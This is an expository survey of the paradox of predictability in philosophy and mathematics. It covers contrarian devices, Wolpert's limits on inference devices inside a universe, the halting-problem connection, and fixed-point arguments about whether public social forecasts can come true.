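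Syrakos thinks this diagnosis is mostly correct, but shows that a predictor needn't be part of the universe to have the problem. Imagine a universe that consists of a row of five dominoes and a heavy block. Someone outside it pushes over the first domino. If the block sits in a slot just after the last domino, it props that domino up. If it sits in a slot further on, the last domino falls. A demon outside the universe can easily predict the result in either case. But suppose the demon must use the block to show its prediction, putting it in the near slot to mean "the last domino will fall" and in the far slot to mean "it will stay up". Either prediction will be wrong, because showing it affects the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers would not count this demon as an outside predictor, since their outside predictor never affects anything.

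Dorst raises a more serious objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. The fact that a prediction has to be a physical event doesn't by itself explain why a perfect predictor inside the universe can't coexist with a working contrarian device, when each seems possible without the other.

### Could a perfect inside predictor exist?

Ismael answers that the contrarian device is possible but the perfect inside predictor is not. She compares the paradox with puzzles about time travel. In one of Earman's examples, a rocket can fire a probe that travels into the past. It fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. So it seems that the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't. Consistent histories exist, but in them something has to go wrong, such as the sensor failing or the probe missing.

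A perfect predictor inside the universe would bring information that fixes the future to a device built to prevent that future. If both worked perfectly, the starting state of the universe would have to contain some accident that kept them from meeting. Ismael thinks it would be very surprising if ordinary deterministic physics, without time travel, needed such accidents. She concludes that the predictor never gets the data it needs, because no part of the universe can learn the universe's total state.

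Ismael also explains why the prediction would go wrong even if the predictor had all the data. Any calculation of the device's act has to include the predictor's own prediction. The predictor therefore has to predict what it will predict, and then it has to change that prediction. She calls this interference. Keeping the prediction hidden from the device removes the interference, and so does letting someone else supply the device's input.

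Her comparison with time travel makes the situation look stranger than it is. In the default case above, no accident occurs. The predictor has perfect data, prints 0 because it must print something, and is wrong. An accident is needed only if the printed prediction has to be right. Interference is therefore enough to explain the failure, and the claim that the predictor can't get its data is a separate reason to doubt that such a predictor exists.

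Garrett and Joaquin make a similar criticism, arguing that the paradox can be resolved without denying that a perfect inside predictor could exist. They compare it to saying "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow" and then adding that hearing this will make you choose something else. The two claims can't both be true, but nobody would explain this by arguing that it is impossible to know what people have for breakfast. On their view, a perfect predictor could still be unable to give a true forecast to someone who will act against it, just as no amount of knowledge would let a person truly say aloud that she is silent.

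Whether such a predictor counts as perfect depends on what "predict" means. Ismael's "natural oracle" can predict all future events. If predicting an event only means knowing it in advance, such an oracle is compatible with a device that only reads slips of paper, but the device rules it out, whatever data it has, if predicting means being able to announce any event to anyone at any time.

Dorst agrees with Garrett and Joaquin that the combination is logically impossible, but thinks one should still look for an explanation. Mathematicians likewise look for a proof that shows why a theorem is true even when they already have a proof that it is. Similarly, if someone asks what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object, it is correct to reply that the two can't both exist, but more useful to explain that there is no largest possible force and that whether an object moves depends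 on the forces on it.

He also thinks that Ismael's explanation, which relies on what the predictor can't know, doesn't cover a lucky guess. Suppose the predictor gathers a great deal of data about a past moment, then stops and guesses that it has found everything. It doesn't know the total state, but its guess could be right. If it is, and the predictor applies the true laws correctly and feeds the result to a contrarian device, the same contradiction follows. Limited precision doesn't explain the failure either, because an engineer can build a device that works even if a lever is slightly out of place, and a predictor with slightly imprecise data could foresee what such a device would do.

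Dorst also doubts that the total state is always unknowable. He imagines a universe with clearly labelled edges and laws like those of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. A creature there might explore the whole grid and work out what state it was in at some past moment. Ismael could reply that the creature would never be certain the edges were real. But Dorst points out that if knowledge required such certainty, nobody could know that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100 million kilograms.

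### Laws that summarise

Dorst's own explanation, which Ismael put forward in a 2016 book and later dropped, depends on what laws of nature are. Many philosophers think that laws govern, meaning that they exist now and produce the future or at least constrain it. The rival view, known as Humeanism after David Hume, is that laws are patterns in everything that ever happens. David Lewis's version is the best-system view that Earman also defended, in which the laws are part of the summary of history that best combines simplicity with information.

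Dorst compares Humean laws to a melody, which is made up of its notes and doesn't produce them. Suppose a predictor has the right past state, calculates correctly from what it takes to be the laws, and tells a contrarian device the result. The device does the opposite. The supposed laws then imply something that didn't happen, so they can't be a true summary of history and were never the laws. The predictor had to be wrong about the laws because its own prediction and the device's response are part of the history that the laws summarise. Any prediction it announced would have led to a history that didn't fit the laws it used.

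Dorst thinks this failure is a mystery if laws govern. He imagines that God wrote the whole history of the world in plain English on a stone tablet, and that you find it in your garden. You read which light a contrarian device will flash and tell the device, and it flashes the other light. The tablet is true, so you must have misread it, however many times you checked. Like the tablet, governing laws would already be there to be found, and nothing would explain why you are bound to get them wrong.

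Dorst admits that his solution has a serious drawback because it works only if there are no facts yet about the future when the predictor guesses. If future events are already as real as past ones, the best summary of history is already settled, and the predictor could guess it. Dorst therefore needs the view that only the present exists, or that the past and present exist and reality grows as time passes. Either view is hard to combine with relativity, which has no universal present.

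The failure also probably doesn't need this kind of explanation. In a story Dorst tells, Avi makes an educated guess at the laws and the state of the universe at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a contrarian device and feed the result to the device. If he succeeds, her guess must have been wrong. Dorst finds it bizarre that Trey's plans could have any bearing on a guess about the distant past.

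Someone who believes in governing laws has a simple reply. The laws allow histories in which Avi guesses correctly and histories in which Trey calculates correctly and the device works as he planned, but none in which both happen. If Avi is right, then Trey makes a mistake, or the device jams, or he gives up and goes home. Trey's success is therefore evidence that Avi was wrong, just as a wet street is evidence that it rained earlier. It doesn't cause her earlier guess to be wrong, and nothing prevents her from guessing correctly. Dorst himself says it is obvious why a predictor that must tell the device its answer can't guess the device's act. The same reason applies to guessing the state and the laws, because the act follows from them. A correct guess at both, correctly worked out, would also give the act.

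### Gijsbers and the halting problem

Victor Gijsbers thinks the paradox comes from Turing's work on computability. According to Takács, who follows him closely, Gijsbers argues that the paradox arises as long as something in the universe can carry out the predictor's procedure, even if the predictor is outside the universe and reveals nothing.

Suppose an outside predictor uses a program F, which takes a full description of a universe and outputs whether a certain lamp in it will ever come on. A device inside the universe controls the lamp and has a copy of F and a description of its own universe, which may be short if the universe started out simple. The device runs F on that description. If F answers "yes", the device leaves the lamp off forever. If F answers "no", it turns the lamp on. If F never answers, the lamp stays off. So F, and therefore the predictor, gives either a wrong answer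 or none, even though the predictor is outside the universe and never communicates with anyone inside. The device plays the same role as the program Q in the proof that the halting problem has no solution.

Rummens replied that this is a real example but that the others don't stem from it. The device that reads a slip of paper is simple, and nothing about it is undecidable. With the default rule, both the inside and outside predictors can work out that the slip will show 0 and the device will do 1. The outside predictor in Gijsbers's example can also switch to a different program that predicts this particular lamp correctly. The device can't switch in response, because nothing from outside ever reaches it.

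Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns events with no deadline, while the paradox concerns an act at a known time. Suppose the question is whether the lamp will be on at noon. If F works by simulating the universe step by step up to noon, the device has to run the whole simulation before it can reverse the answer, so it will still be calculating at noon. The lamp will be off, as F correctly predicts. The device can make F wrong only if F is a shortcut that finishes before noon. In that case, F is like the program meant to predict all others faster than they run.

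Ismael also denies that the obstacle to prediction is computational, in reply to Seth Lloyd's argument that the halting problem helps explain why people feel free. Even if a machine could solve the halting problem and simulated your next decision, you could look at the result and do something else. She is right about machines that announce their results. The contrarian device would defeat even a predictor that could solve every problem Turing proved no program can solve. Gijsbers has found a different limit, which applies to unannounced predictions, but only when the question has no deadline and the predictor is bound to one procedure. In both cases, the predictor's answer is reversed, and the reversed answer becomes the fact that the predictor was asked about.

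Gijsbers suggests that the paradox still feels odd to people who know the proof because people tend to think it is always up to them whether to reason and predict rationally, whatever their surroundings. He says the paradox shows that this is a mistake.

### The paradox without words

Syrakos argues that the paradox disappears if we describe it in purely physical terms. In the domino universe, "predicting" the last domino by placing the block means arranging for either the block to be in the near slot and the last domino to fall, or the block to be in the far slot and the last domino to stay up. Both arrangements are physically impossible, and nobody would find it paradoxical that the demon can't carry out the instruction. The task looks like a test of knowledge because we call the block's position a prediction.

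The same thing can happen with quantities. Syrakos describes an exam in which a student holds a pencil one metre above the ground and then drops it. The student must predict what a timer will show when the pencil lands, and must indicate the prediction by holding the pencil for that number of seconds before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so if the student predicts 2 seconds, the pencil lands at 2.45. A prediction of p seconds gives p + 0.45, which is never equal to p, so even a student who understands falling bodies perfectly will fail.

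Syrakos also stresses that people choose what a mark means by convention, which suggests a way out. Suppose the predictor and its friends agree that a printed 0 means "the device will do 1". The device responds only to the printed digit, so when the predictor prints 0, the device does 1, and everyone who knows the code receives a true prediction. A simple contrarian device therefore defeats one way of writing a prediction down. However, Ismael considers devices that can recognise predictions in many forms. If such a device knew the code, as the friends do, it would do 0 and make the prediction false again.

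Syrakos concludes that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. This is right about outside predictors that don't interfere, but too strong about inside predictors. If a deterministic universe contains a contrarian device, no machine in that universe could, even in principle, announce any future event to anyone who asked.

### Does determinism contradict itself?

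Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that "scientific" determinism contradicts itself. Her argument assumes a predictor that is right about every event, so that Pₙ = Eₙ, where Eₙ is the nth event and Pₙ the prediction of it. A contrarian device then guarantees at least one event for which Pₙ ≠ Eₙ. This is a real contradiction, but it depends on three assumptions: the laws are deterministic, a predictor inside the universe is always right even when it has to announce its predictions, and a contrarian device receives one of those predictions and works. Giving up any one of them removes the contradiction.

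In the default case, the laws are deterministic and the device works, but the predictor prints 0 and is wrong. The assumption to give up is therefore that the predictor is always right. The case is consistent, which is enough to prove that deterministic laws don't contradict themselves. "Scientific" determinism, which includes the claim that every event is predictable from within the universe, is false there if a prediction has to reach whoever it concerns, but only because that universe contains a contrarian device. The definition alone doesn't produce the contradiction, so the argument would not apply to a universe whose laws allowed no such devices.

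Takács thinks that the deeper problem is self-prediction, and that Rummens and Cuypers overlooked it by treating the predictor and the device as separate. In her adaptation of MacKay's example, Peter's brain is a deterministic machine, and his computer has the laws L and a complete description S of his brain and everything that affects it. The computer deduces his future decision P from L and S and shows it to him. Seeing P changes his brain, so the description is now S′, which is S together with the news of P. She says a different decision P′ may follow from L and S′, so the prediction, which was correct until Peter read it, becomes obsolete.

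A valid deduction can't become obsolete in this way. If P follows from L and S, it also follows from L and S together with any further information. So if Peter reads P and then does something else, P never followed from L and S. S must have left out the screen or the effect of reading it, and the prediction was wrong from the start. A computer with complete data would have to allow for the effect of its own display. If Peter always does the opposite of what he reads, no prediction it displays will be right. But if the prediction doesn't make him change his mind, the computer can show him a correct one. Takács's claim that a person can never predict their own decision therefore doesn't follow from the example.

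### Predicting one's own choices

People predict their own lives from the inside, and they act on their predictions. In a 2019 paper, Ismael treats this as an advantage as well as an obstacle. Suppose a computer built to answer every factual question is asked, "Is the answer about to appear on this screen 'no'?" It can't answer truthfully, because either answer makes itself false. If the question is whether the answer will be "yes", either answer makes itself true. Ismael thinks that decisions resemble the second question. Whatever a person decides, the thought "this is what I am deciding" can't turn out to be false, so evidence about the decision doesn't constrain it. Whether they will then do what they decided is less certain, since someone who decides to get up early may still stay in bed.

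Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, uses interference to explain why the future seems open and the past doesn't. Any prediction a person accepts about his own actions can become a reason to do something else, so his beliefs about his future can't settle until he acts. In her example, a man settles on the cautious option after a night of indecision, but when his partner says she knew he would, he angrily does the opposite. Ismael compares predicting one's own actions to reaching for something floating in water and pushing it away with the same movement. She thinks the usual explanation, that people know less about the future because traces such as footprints and fossils record only the past, is not enough. More information wouldn't help the man, because what will happen isn't independent of his attempt to know it.

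Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, doubt that this explains as much as Ismael hopes. People have never had nearly enough data or computing power to predict the future in detail, including while human experience of time was evolving. If being unable to predict the future makes it feel open, this practical inability is enough to explain the feeling, and showing that prediction is also impossible in principle adds nothing to the explanation.

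Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that a finite machine can't predict itself in full detail, since it has no room for a complete description of itself. But rough self-prediction is common, and they give an example. Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. She collects a huge amount of information and weighs it up. Her friend Janet privately thinks that Pippa will obviously stay. During a break, Pippa has the same thought about herself, for the same reasons. Then she resumes deliberating and decides to stay. They suggest that one process in her mind was deliberating while another predicted the result, and that the prediction had no effect on the deliberation.

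Ismael's argument depends on the fact that Pippa could have used her prediction as a reason to leave. But a prediction fails only if the person acts against it, and Pippa didn't. Her forecast was about as safe as an astronomer's forecast of Jupiter because neither affected the outcome. If the thought that she was bound to stay had irritated her into accepting the job, she would have been her own contrarian device. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that people may differ in how well they can keep the two processes apart, and propose testing whether those who do it easily also experience time differently.

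## Can any device inside a universe answer every question about it?

David Wolpert, a physicist now at the Santa Fe Institute, proved that no machine inside a universe can correctly answer every question about that universe, whatever the universe's laws are and even if it contains no contrarian devices. He set out the theory in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and simplified it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

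### Histories, setups and conclusions

Wolpert starts with the set U of all histories that the laws allow. Each history u determines every fact, including tomorrow's weather, what a programmer types and what a screen shows, so each of these is a function of u.

An inference device is a pair of such functions. The setup, X(u), is how someone has prepared the device, including the question, the data and the program. The conclusion, Y(u), is the device's answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history, so a sign that always reads "yes" is not an inference device.

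Suppose a meteorologist types "Will it be cloudy at noon?" into a computer at 9 a.m., and at 11 the screen shows yes or no. X is what she typed, Y is what the screen shows, and the quantity Γ is the state of the sky at noon. The definition doesn't restrict the order of events, so it also covers observing the present with a telescope and recording the past in a diary.

A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X = x,

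Y = +1 if Γ = γ, and Y = −1 if Γ ≠ γ.

In other words, for each possible value there is a way of preparing the device that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories:

| History | X | Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Γ can be 1 or 2, so there are two questions to check. Setup 1 is for "Is Γ equal to 1?" and occurs in histories a and c. In a, Γ is 1 and the device answers yes. In c, Γ is 2 and the device answers no. Setup 2 is for "Is Γ equal to 2?" and occurs only in b, where Γ is 1 and the device answers no. All three answers are right, so the device weakly infers Γ.

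The device easily gets credit for Setup 2, because that setup occurs in only one history and the device just has to say no there. Wolpert points out that a device can pass this test without knowing what question it is answering. His definition is deliberately undemanding, which makes his negative results stronger, because a device that fails this test would also fail any stricter one.

### A question that every device gets wrong

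Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer it, the device needs a setup for "Is your answer yes?" and another for "Is your answer no?" The correct reply to "Is your answer no?" is +1 when Y is −1, and −1 when Y is +1. The correct reply is therefore always −Y, and the device would need a setup that guarantees

Y = −Y.

Neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so no such setup exists. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one quantity, a result Wolpert calls the first Laplace's demon theorem. In the three-history example, the device must say whether its own answer is no. Setup 1 fails in history a, where the device answers yes although its answer is not no. Setup 2 fails in history b, where it answers no although its answer is no.

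Ismael's question to the computer about what would appear on its screen works in the same way. But the question doesn't have to mention the device. In the three-cell universe, let the right cell at tick 1 be the device's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The law moves that value to the middle cell at tick 2 and to the left cell at tick 3. Suppose the question is whether the left cell will hold a 0 at tick 3. If the device answers yes, the left cell will hold a 1. If it answers no, the left cell will hold a 0. Either answer is wrong, although nothing in this universe is designed to read the answer and do the opposite.

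Wolpert gives a general recipe for such questions. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the computer's screen shows yes at 11 a.m. Suppose someone asks the computer, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" If the laws work backwards as well as forwards, the universe will be outside H exactly when the screen doesn't show yes at 11. Whether the screen shows yes or no at 11, the answer is therefore wrong, however long the computer has to calculate. Its program may even contain the right answer, but the screen can't be showing it. A device that stays silent avoids the mistake but doesn't answer the question.

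Adding more predictors doesn't make it possible to answer every question. Wolpert proved that for any single quantity there is a device that infers it, but this means only that a suitable pair of functions exists, and the device may be physically impossible to build. If such devices can be built, Laplace could build a second demon to answer the question that defeated the first, a third to answer the question that defeated the second, and so on, with an overseer to pass each question to a suitable demon. But the overseer still has to give a final yes or no, and the way Laplace prepares the whole team is a setup. The team is therefore an inference device too, and it gets "Is the team's answer no?" wrong.

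The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light. It works in a universe with only two possible histories, so it doesn't require infinity. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would get this question wrong. The proof also covers answers given after the event, so no camera or archive can correctly answer every question about the past.

### Two devices that ask about each other

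A question that one device can't answer may be easy for another. Alice can't correctly answer "Is your answer no?", but Bob may be able to see her answer and report it. Wolpert therefore asked whether two devices could infer each other.

He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Bob and Alice are distinguishable if what someone asks Bob never limits what someone can ask Alice. This is possible in a deterministic universe, because the different combinations can belong to histories with different starting states. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other:

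1. Suppose that devices 1 and 2 are distinguishable and infer each other.
2. Device 1 then has a setup x₁ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is device 2's answer yes?" In every history with X₁ = x₁, therefore, Y₁ = Y₂.
3. Device 2 has a setup x₂ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is device 1's answer no?" In every history with X₂ = x₂, therefore, Y₂ = −Y₁.
4. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

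In Wolpert's illustration, someone asks Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at 11, and asks Alice whether Bob will *not* be thinking "yes" at 11. There are four possible outcomes:

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Is Bob right? | Is Alice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Exactly one of them is right every time. Neither has been asked about their own answer, but together the two questions form a loop.

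The devices can infer each other if they are not distinguishable. Suppose a single dial sets up both. Their answers always match when it points to 1 and are always opposite when it points to 2. Each device can answer "Is the other's answer yes?" with the dial at 1 and "Is the other's answer no?" with the dial at 2. The contradiction never arises because the dial can't point to 1 for one device and 2 for the other.

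In *Inferring the Limits on Reality*, Ananthaswamy (2015) treats the present and future selves of Laplace's demon as two devices and concludes from the theorem that the present demon can't know for certain what the future one will conclude. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that two distinguishable devices can't each infer the other. If the two selves are distinguishable, a demon that will always correctly remember its earlier conclusions can't also be certain of its later ones, but a forgetful demon might be. But the two selves may not be distinguishable, because the demon's setup today may limit its possible setups tomorrow.

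### At most one universal device

Wolpert also defined a relation between inference devices, called strong inference, that resembles the way a universal Turing machine simulates other machines. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setup x₂ of device 2 and each of the questions "Is Y₂ yes?" and "Is Y₂ no?", device 1 has a setup that guarantees both that X₂ = x₂ and that Y₁ is the correct answer. Device 1 can do this without controlling device 2 in the ordinary sense, by reading how someone has set up device 2, as long as the reading counts as part of device 1's own setup.

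No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, then for any setup p of device 1, device 2 would have a setup q that guarantees X₁ = p and Y₂ = −Y₁. Device 1 would in turn have a setup r that guarantees X₂ = q and Y₁ = Y₂. In a history with X₁ = r, device 2 has setup q, so Y₂ would equal both Y₁ and −Y₁, which is impossible.

A universe can contain at most one universal device, meaning one that strongly infers all the others and weakly infers every quantity on some chosen list. Wolpert loosely summarizes this by saying that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, but the theorem allows device 1 to strongly infer device 2 while device 3 strongly infers device 4. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a universe contains a universal device, and the list can never include every quantity, because it must leave out the device's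 own conclusion. Wolpert jokingly calls the limit of one, together with the result about distinguishable devices, a "monotheism theorem".

A universal device would also need infinitely many setups if a copy of it existed. To strongly infer another device, a device needs two setups for each setup of the other, one for each question. A copy has as many setups as the original, so an original with finitely many has too few. Wolpert counts the same physical machine a moment later as a copy, so any machine that is ever universal must have infinitely many setups, and it can be universal at only one moment.

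Wolpert also considers finite devices that keep track of which question they are answering, and similar counting limits what they can ask. Suppose one such device, Bob, can consider ten questions. Another device, Alice, needs 20 questions to ask, for each of Bob's ten, whether he is considering it and answering yes, and whether he is considering it and answering no. Bob would then need 40 questions to ask the same about Alice, but he has only ten. So no two finite devices of this kind can ask everything about each other, and none can ask everything about itself.

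These results are compatible with Wolpert's (2024) argument, in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, that a universe could contain a computer that simulates all of it, including the computer itself. The argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which allows a program to work with a complete copy of its own text. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), it also assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a standard computer program could reproduce any physical process we can observe. The universe would also need a description short enough for the computer to hold. But even a computer with a perfect model of itself couldn't correctly answer yes or no to "Is your answer no?", because either answer would be false.

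### How much do the theorems rule out?

These limits do not apply to Laplace's intelligence if it is outside the universe. In any one history, an inside device has one setup and gives one answer, and that answer is part of the history. The woman with pencil and paper can answer any number of questions about the same history of the three cells, and none of her answers is part of that history. If we counted her as part of the universe, she would get the question about her own answer wrong. Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

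A device inside a universe may fail to answer very few questions. The three-cell universe has eight histories, one for each starting state, and a yes-or-no quantity can divide them into two groups in 127 ways. A device with a different setup in each history would weakly infer 126 of these 127 quantities, all except its own conclusion. These inferences are easy because each setup occurs in only one history, and no single cell could be such a device. Still, the theorem alone guarantees only one failure. Wolpert says of his limits that "often they are not relevant", because people usually want answers to particular questions.

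Limits on answering ordinary questions usually depend on a universe's particular laws. In the model of classical particles in *The View from Within*, an observer learns about other things by interacting with them. If the observer's record is its own complete state, and it starts with only partial information about the system it measures with, it can learn at most half of the variables that describe another system. Observers in the model also tend to face stricter limits when predicting the future than when working out the past. These limits apply to quantities such as a particle's position and momentum, but only in a world with the model's laws, whereas Wolpert's theorems hold in every universe but guarantee failure only on questions about the devices themselves.

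Failing to infer something is also different from being wrong about it. To infer the noon sky, a device needs setups that guarantee a correct answer in every history the laws allow. A device could forecast the sky correctly every day in the actual history and still not infer it, because the laws allow another history in which the same setup gives the wrong answer. However, the device does answer wrongly whenever someone asks it the question about its own answer. But perhaps nobody ever will, so a universe could contain a device that correctly answered every question anyone actually asked it.

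According to Ananthaswamy, the physicist Philippe Binder wrote in *Nature* that Wolpert's results "slam the door" on scientific determinism. They do rule out determinism if it means that a machine inside the universe can answer every question about it. But they are compatible with a deterministic law, since they also apply to the three cells, which follow one.

### Being right most of the time

Wolpert also considered devices that are usually right. In this version, each history has a probability. For each question about a quantity, the device uses the setup that does best, scoring +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its accuracy is its average score over all the questions. Accuracy is 1 for a device that is always right, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and 0.5 for one that is right three-quarters of the time.

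Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracies as close to 1 as one likes. His construction gives results like these:

| Bob's setup | Alice's setup | Probability | Their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% | Always match |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | Always opposite |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | Always opposite |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | Always opposite |

Bob uses setup 1, which he has 96% of the time, to answer "Is Alice's answer yes?" Their answers match in 94 of every 96 such cases, so he is right about 98% of the time with this setup. With setup 2 he answers "Is Alice's answer no?" and is always right. His accuracy is about 0.98, and Alice's is the same because the table is symmetric. They are distinguishable, since every combination of setups can occur, but the combinations in which one of them must be wrong are rare.

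The limit is much stricter if Alice and Bob each have two equally likely setups and the setups are statistically independent, so that learning Bob's gives no information about Alice's. The product of their accuracies is then at most 1/4. For example, each can have an accuracy of 1/2 by always being right about one question and guessing on the other. If Bob is perfect, his answer always matches Alice's under one of his setups and is always the opposite under the other. His answer therefore matches hers half the time whatever her setup, so she can only guess.

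Wolpert compares this bound with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Ananthaswamy suggests that such results might help explain why quantum mechanics has an uncertainty principle. So far the resemblance is only in the form of the mathematics. Heisenberg's principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, while Wolpert's result sets a maximum for the product of two accuracies, in a theory that, as he says, has no measure of distance or time.

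### Rukavicka's one-paragraph disproof

Josef Rukavicka published a much shorter argument against the demon in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. *Laplace's Demon*, a 2014 post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, quotes the main part. Someone asks a device that can predict the future whether they will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then does the opposite of what it predicts. The device is wrong, so Rukavicka concludes that Laplace's demon can't exist.

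Lipton's post objects that Rukavicka assumes both that the prediction arrives before the evening is over and that you are free to do the opposite of what it says. That freedom is part of what determinism calls into question. You might hear "television", forget your plan to do the opposite, and watch television.

A reader's comment under the post answers the second objection by replacing the person with a contrarian device, which needs no free will. The reader rightly adds that the argument rules out only infallible predictions that are announced publicly on demand.

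Rukavicka's argument requires someone or something that learns the predictor's answer in time and acts against it. Wolpert's theorem has no such requirement, so it also covers a device whose answer comes late or is never read. But the theorem only guarantees failure on a question tied to the device's own answer, whereas Rukavicka's argument shows that a predictor can fail on an everyday question about television.

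## When can a prediction that is made known still come true?

The person in Rukavicka's story hears "television" and switches on the radio. Someone more agreeable might hear "television" and think it a good idea, and then the same announcement would be right. So whether a public prediction can come true depends on how its audience responds. Let p be the announced prediction and f(p) what happens after that announcement. The announcement is correct if

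p = f(p).

Mathematicians call a value that f leaves unchanged a fixed point of f. A forecast of Jupiter's position has a fixed point because f has the same value for every announcement. For the contrarian device, f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so f has no fixed point. Most forecasts about people fall between these two cases.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described forecasts that come true because people act on them. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail leads its depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail.

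Two papers answered pessimism like Morgenstern's in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered a commodity market, where suppliers plan according to the price they expect, so a published price forecast changes the price. Herbert Simon considered election polls. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the response to it is continuous and bounded.

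For a single number between 0 and 1, a drawing shows why. In a square with the announcement p along the bottom and the result f(p) up the side, the diagonal from bottom left to top right contains all the points where the two are equal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above it. If f is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point p = f(p). Brouwer's theorem extends this to several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

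Suppose that voters lean against the favourite, and that when a pollster announces a share p for her, she gets

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p.

| Announced share | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 57.1% | 57.1% |

The correct announcement solves p = 0.8 − 0.4p, so p = 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.571. If the same election could be repeated, a pollster who didn't know the formula could find this number by announcing the last result each time. If the first announcement were 80%, the results would be 48%, 60.8%, 55.7% and 57.7%. Each announcement would miss by 0.4 times as much as the one before.

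Real voters may not behave like this. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people were more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining. The experiment found no sympathy vote for losing parties. The curve then slopes upwards and may meet the diagonal more than once. In Merton's bank, "everyone will withdraw" and "everyone will stay" would each come true if everyone believed it. Someone who knows exactly how the depositors respond still can't tell from that alone which will happen, because it depends on what she announces.

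Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting "turn out to be those of private predictions", which the forecaster keeps to herself. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, thinks this asks a lot of the forecaster, who has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe her, to find the right announcement. If the voters reacted half as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.2p, the correct announcement would be 66.7%. A correct forecast can therefore exist without anyone finding it, and in some cases there may be none. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

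### An electorate of one thousand, and of one

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was not entitled to assume a continuous curve. An electorate is finite, so a candidate can get 571 or 572 votes but no number in between, and the graph of f is a set of separate points that can cross the diagonal without touching it. Barrow (1998) made the same objection in *In short*, a letter to a newspaper, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

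The objection is correct, as the election above shows if it has 1,000 voters and the results are rounded to whole votes. If the pollster announces 571 votes for the favourite, the formula gives 571.6, so she gets 572. If he announces 572, the formula gives 571.2, so she gets 571. Every other announcement is also wrong.

But the pollster is wrong by one vote in a thousand, which is as accurate as anyone expects a poll to be. If he announces 57%, the favourite gets 57.2%, which rounds to 57%. More generally, suppose that announcing one vote more never changes the result by more than m votes. Somewhere along the row of dots, the result goes from at or above the announcement to below it. The misses on either side of that crossing add up to at most m + 1 votes, so the smaller one is at most half of that. In a large electorate where people respond gradually, this error is tiny.

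The mathematics does not guarantee that people will respond gradually. Aubert also complained that Simon was trying to establish facts about the world by mathematics alone, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* likewise argues that the real burden of Simon's proof is not mathematical. The theorem establishes what follows if the response has a certain shape, but only observation can show whether it does.

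The approximation is less useful for smaller electorates. A single voter who always does the opposite of the forecast is the contrarian device. In that case m is 1, and the error is guaranteed only to be at most one vote out of one.

### Forecasting the device with probabilities

A forecaster might try to escape by announcing a probability. Suppose the device reads p, the announced probability that it will do 1, and then spins a wheel so that it does 1 with probability

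f(p) = 1 − p.

If the forecaster announces a probability of 0.9 that the device will do 1, it does so only a tenth of the time. If she announces 1/2, it does so half the time, so her forecast is correct.

This works only for a forecaster who can't predict where the wheel will stop. In a deterministic universe, an ideal predictor could work that out from how the wheel started. It would then know exactly what the device would do for each p it might announce, so announcing a probability of one half would no longer express what it knew. If it announced certainty instead, with a probability of 0 or 1, it would be wrong every time.

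A device without a wheel can defeat probability forecasts more directly by doing 1 if the announced probability p is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. In the drawing, the line runs along the top of the square as far as the middle, then drops to the bottom, jumping over the diagonal instead of crossing it. Even the best announcement is off by 1/2.

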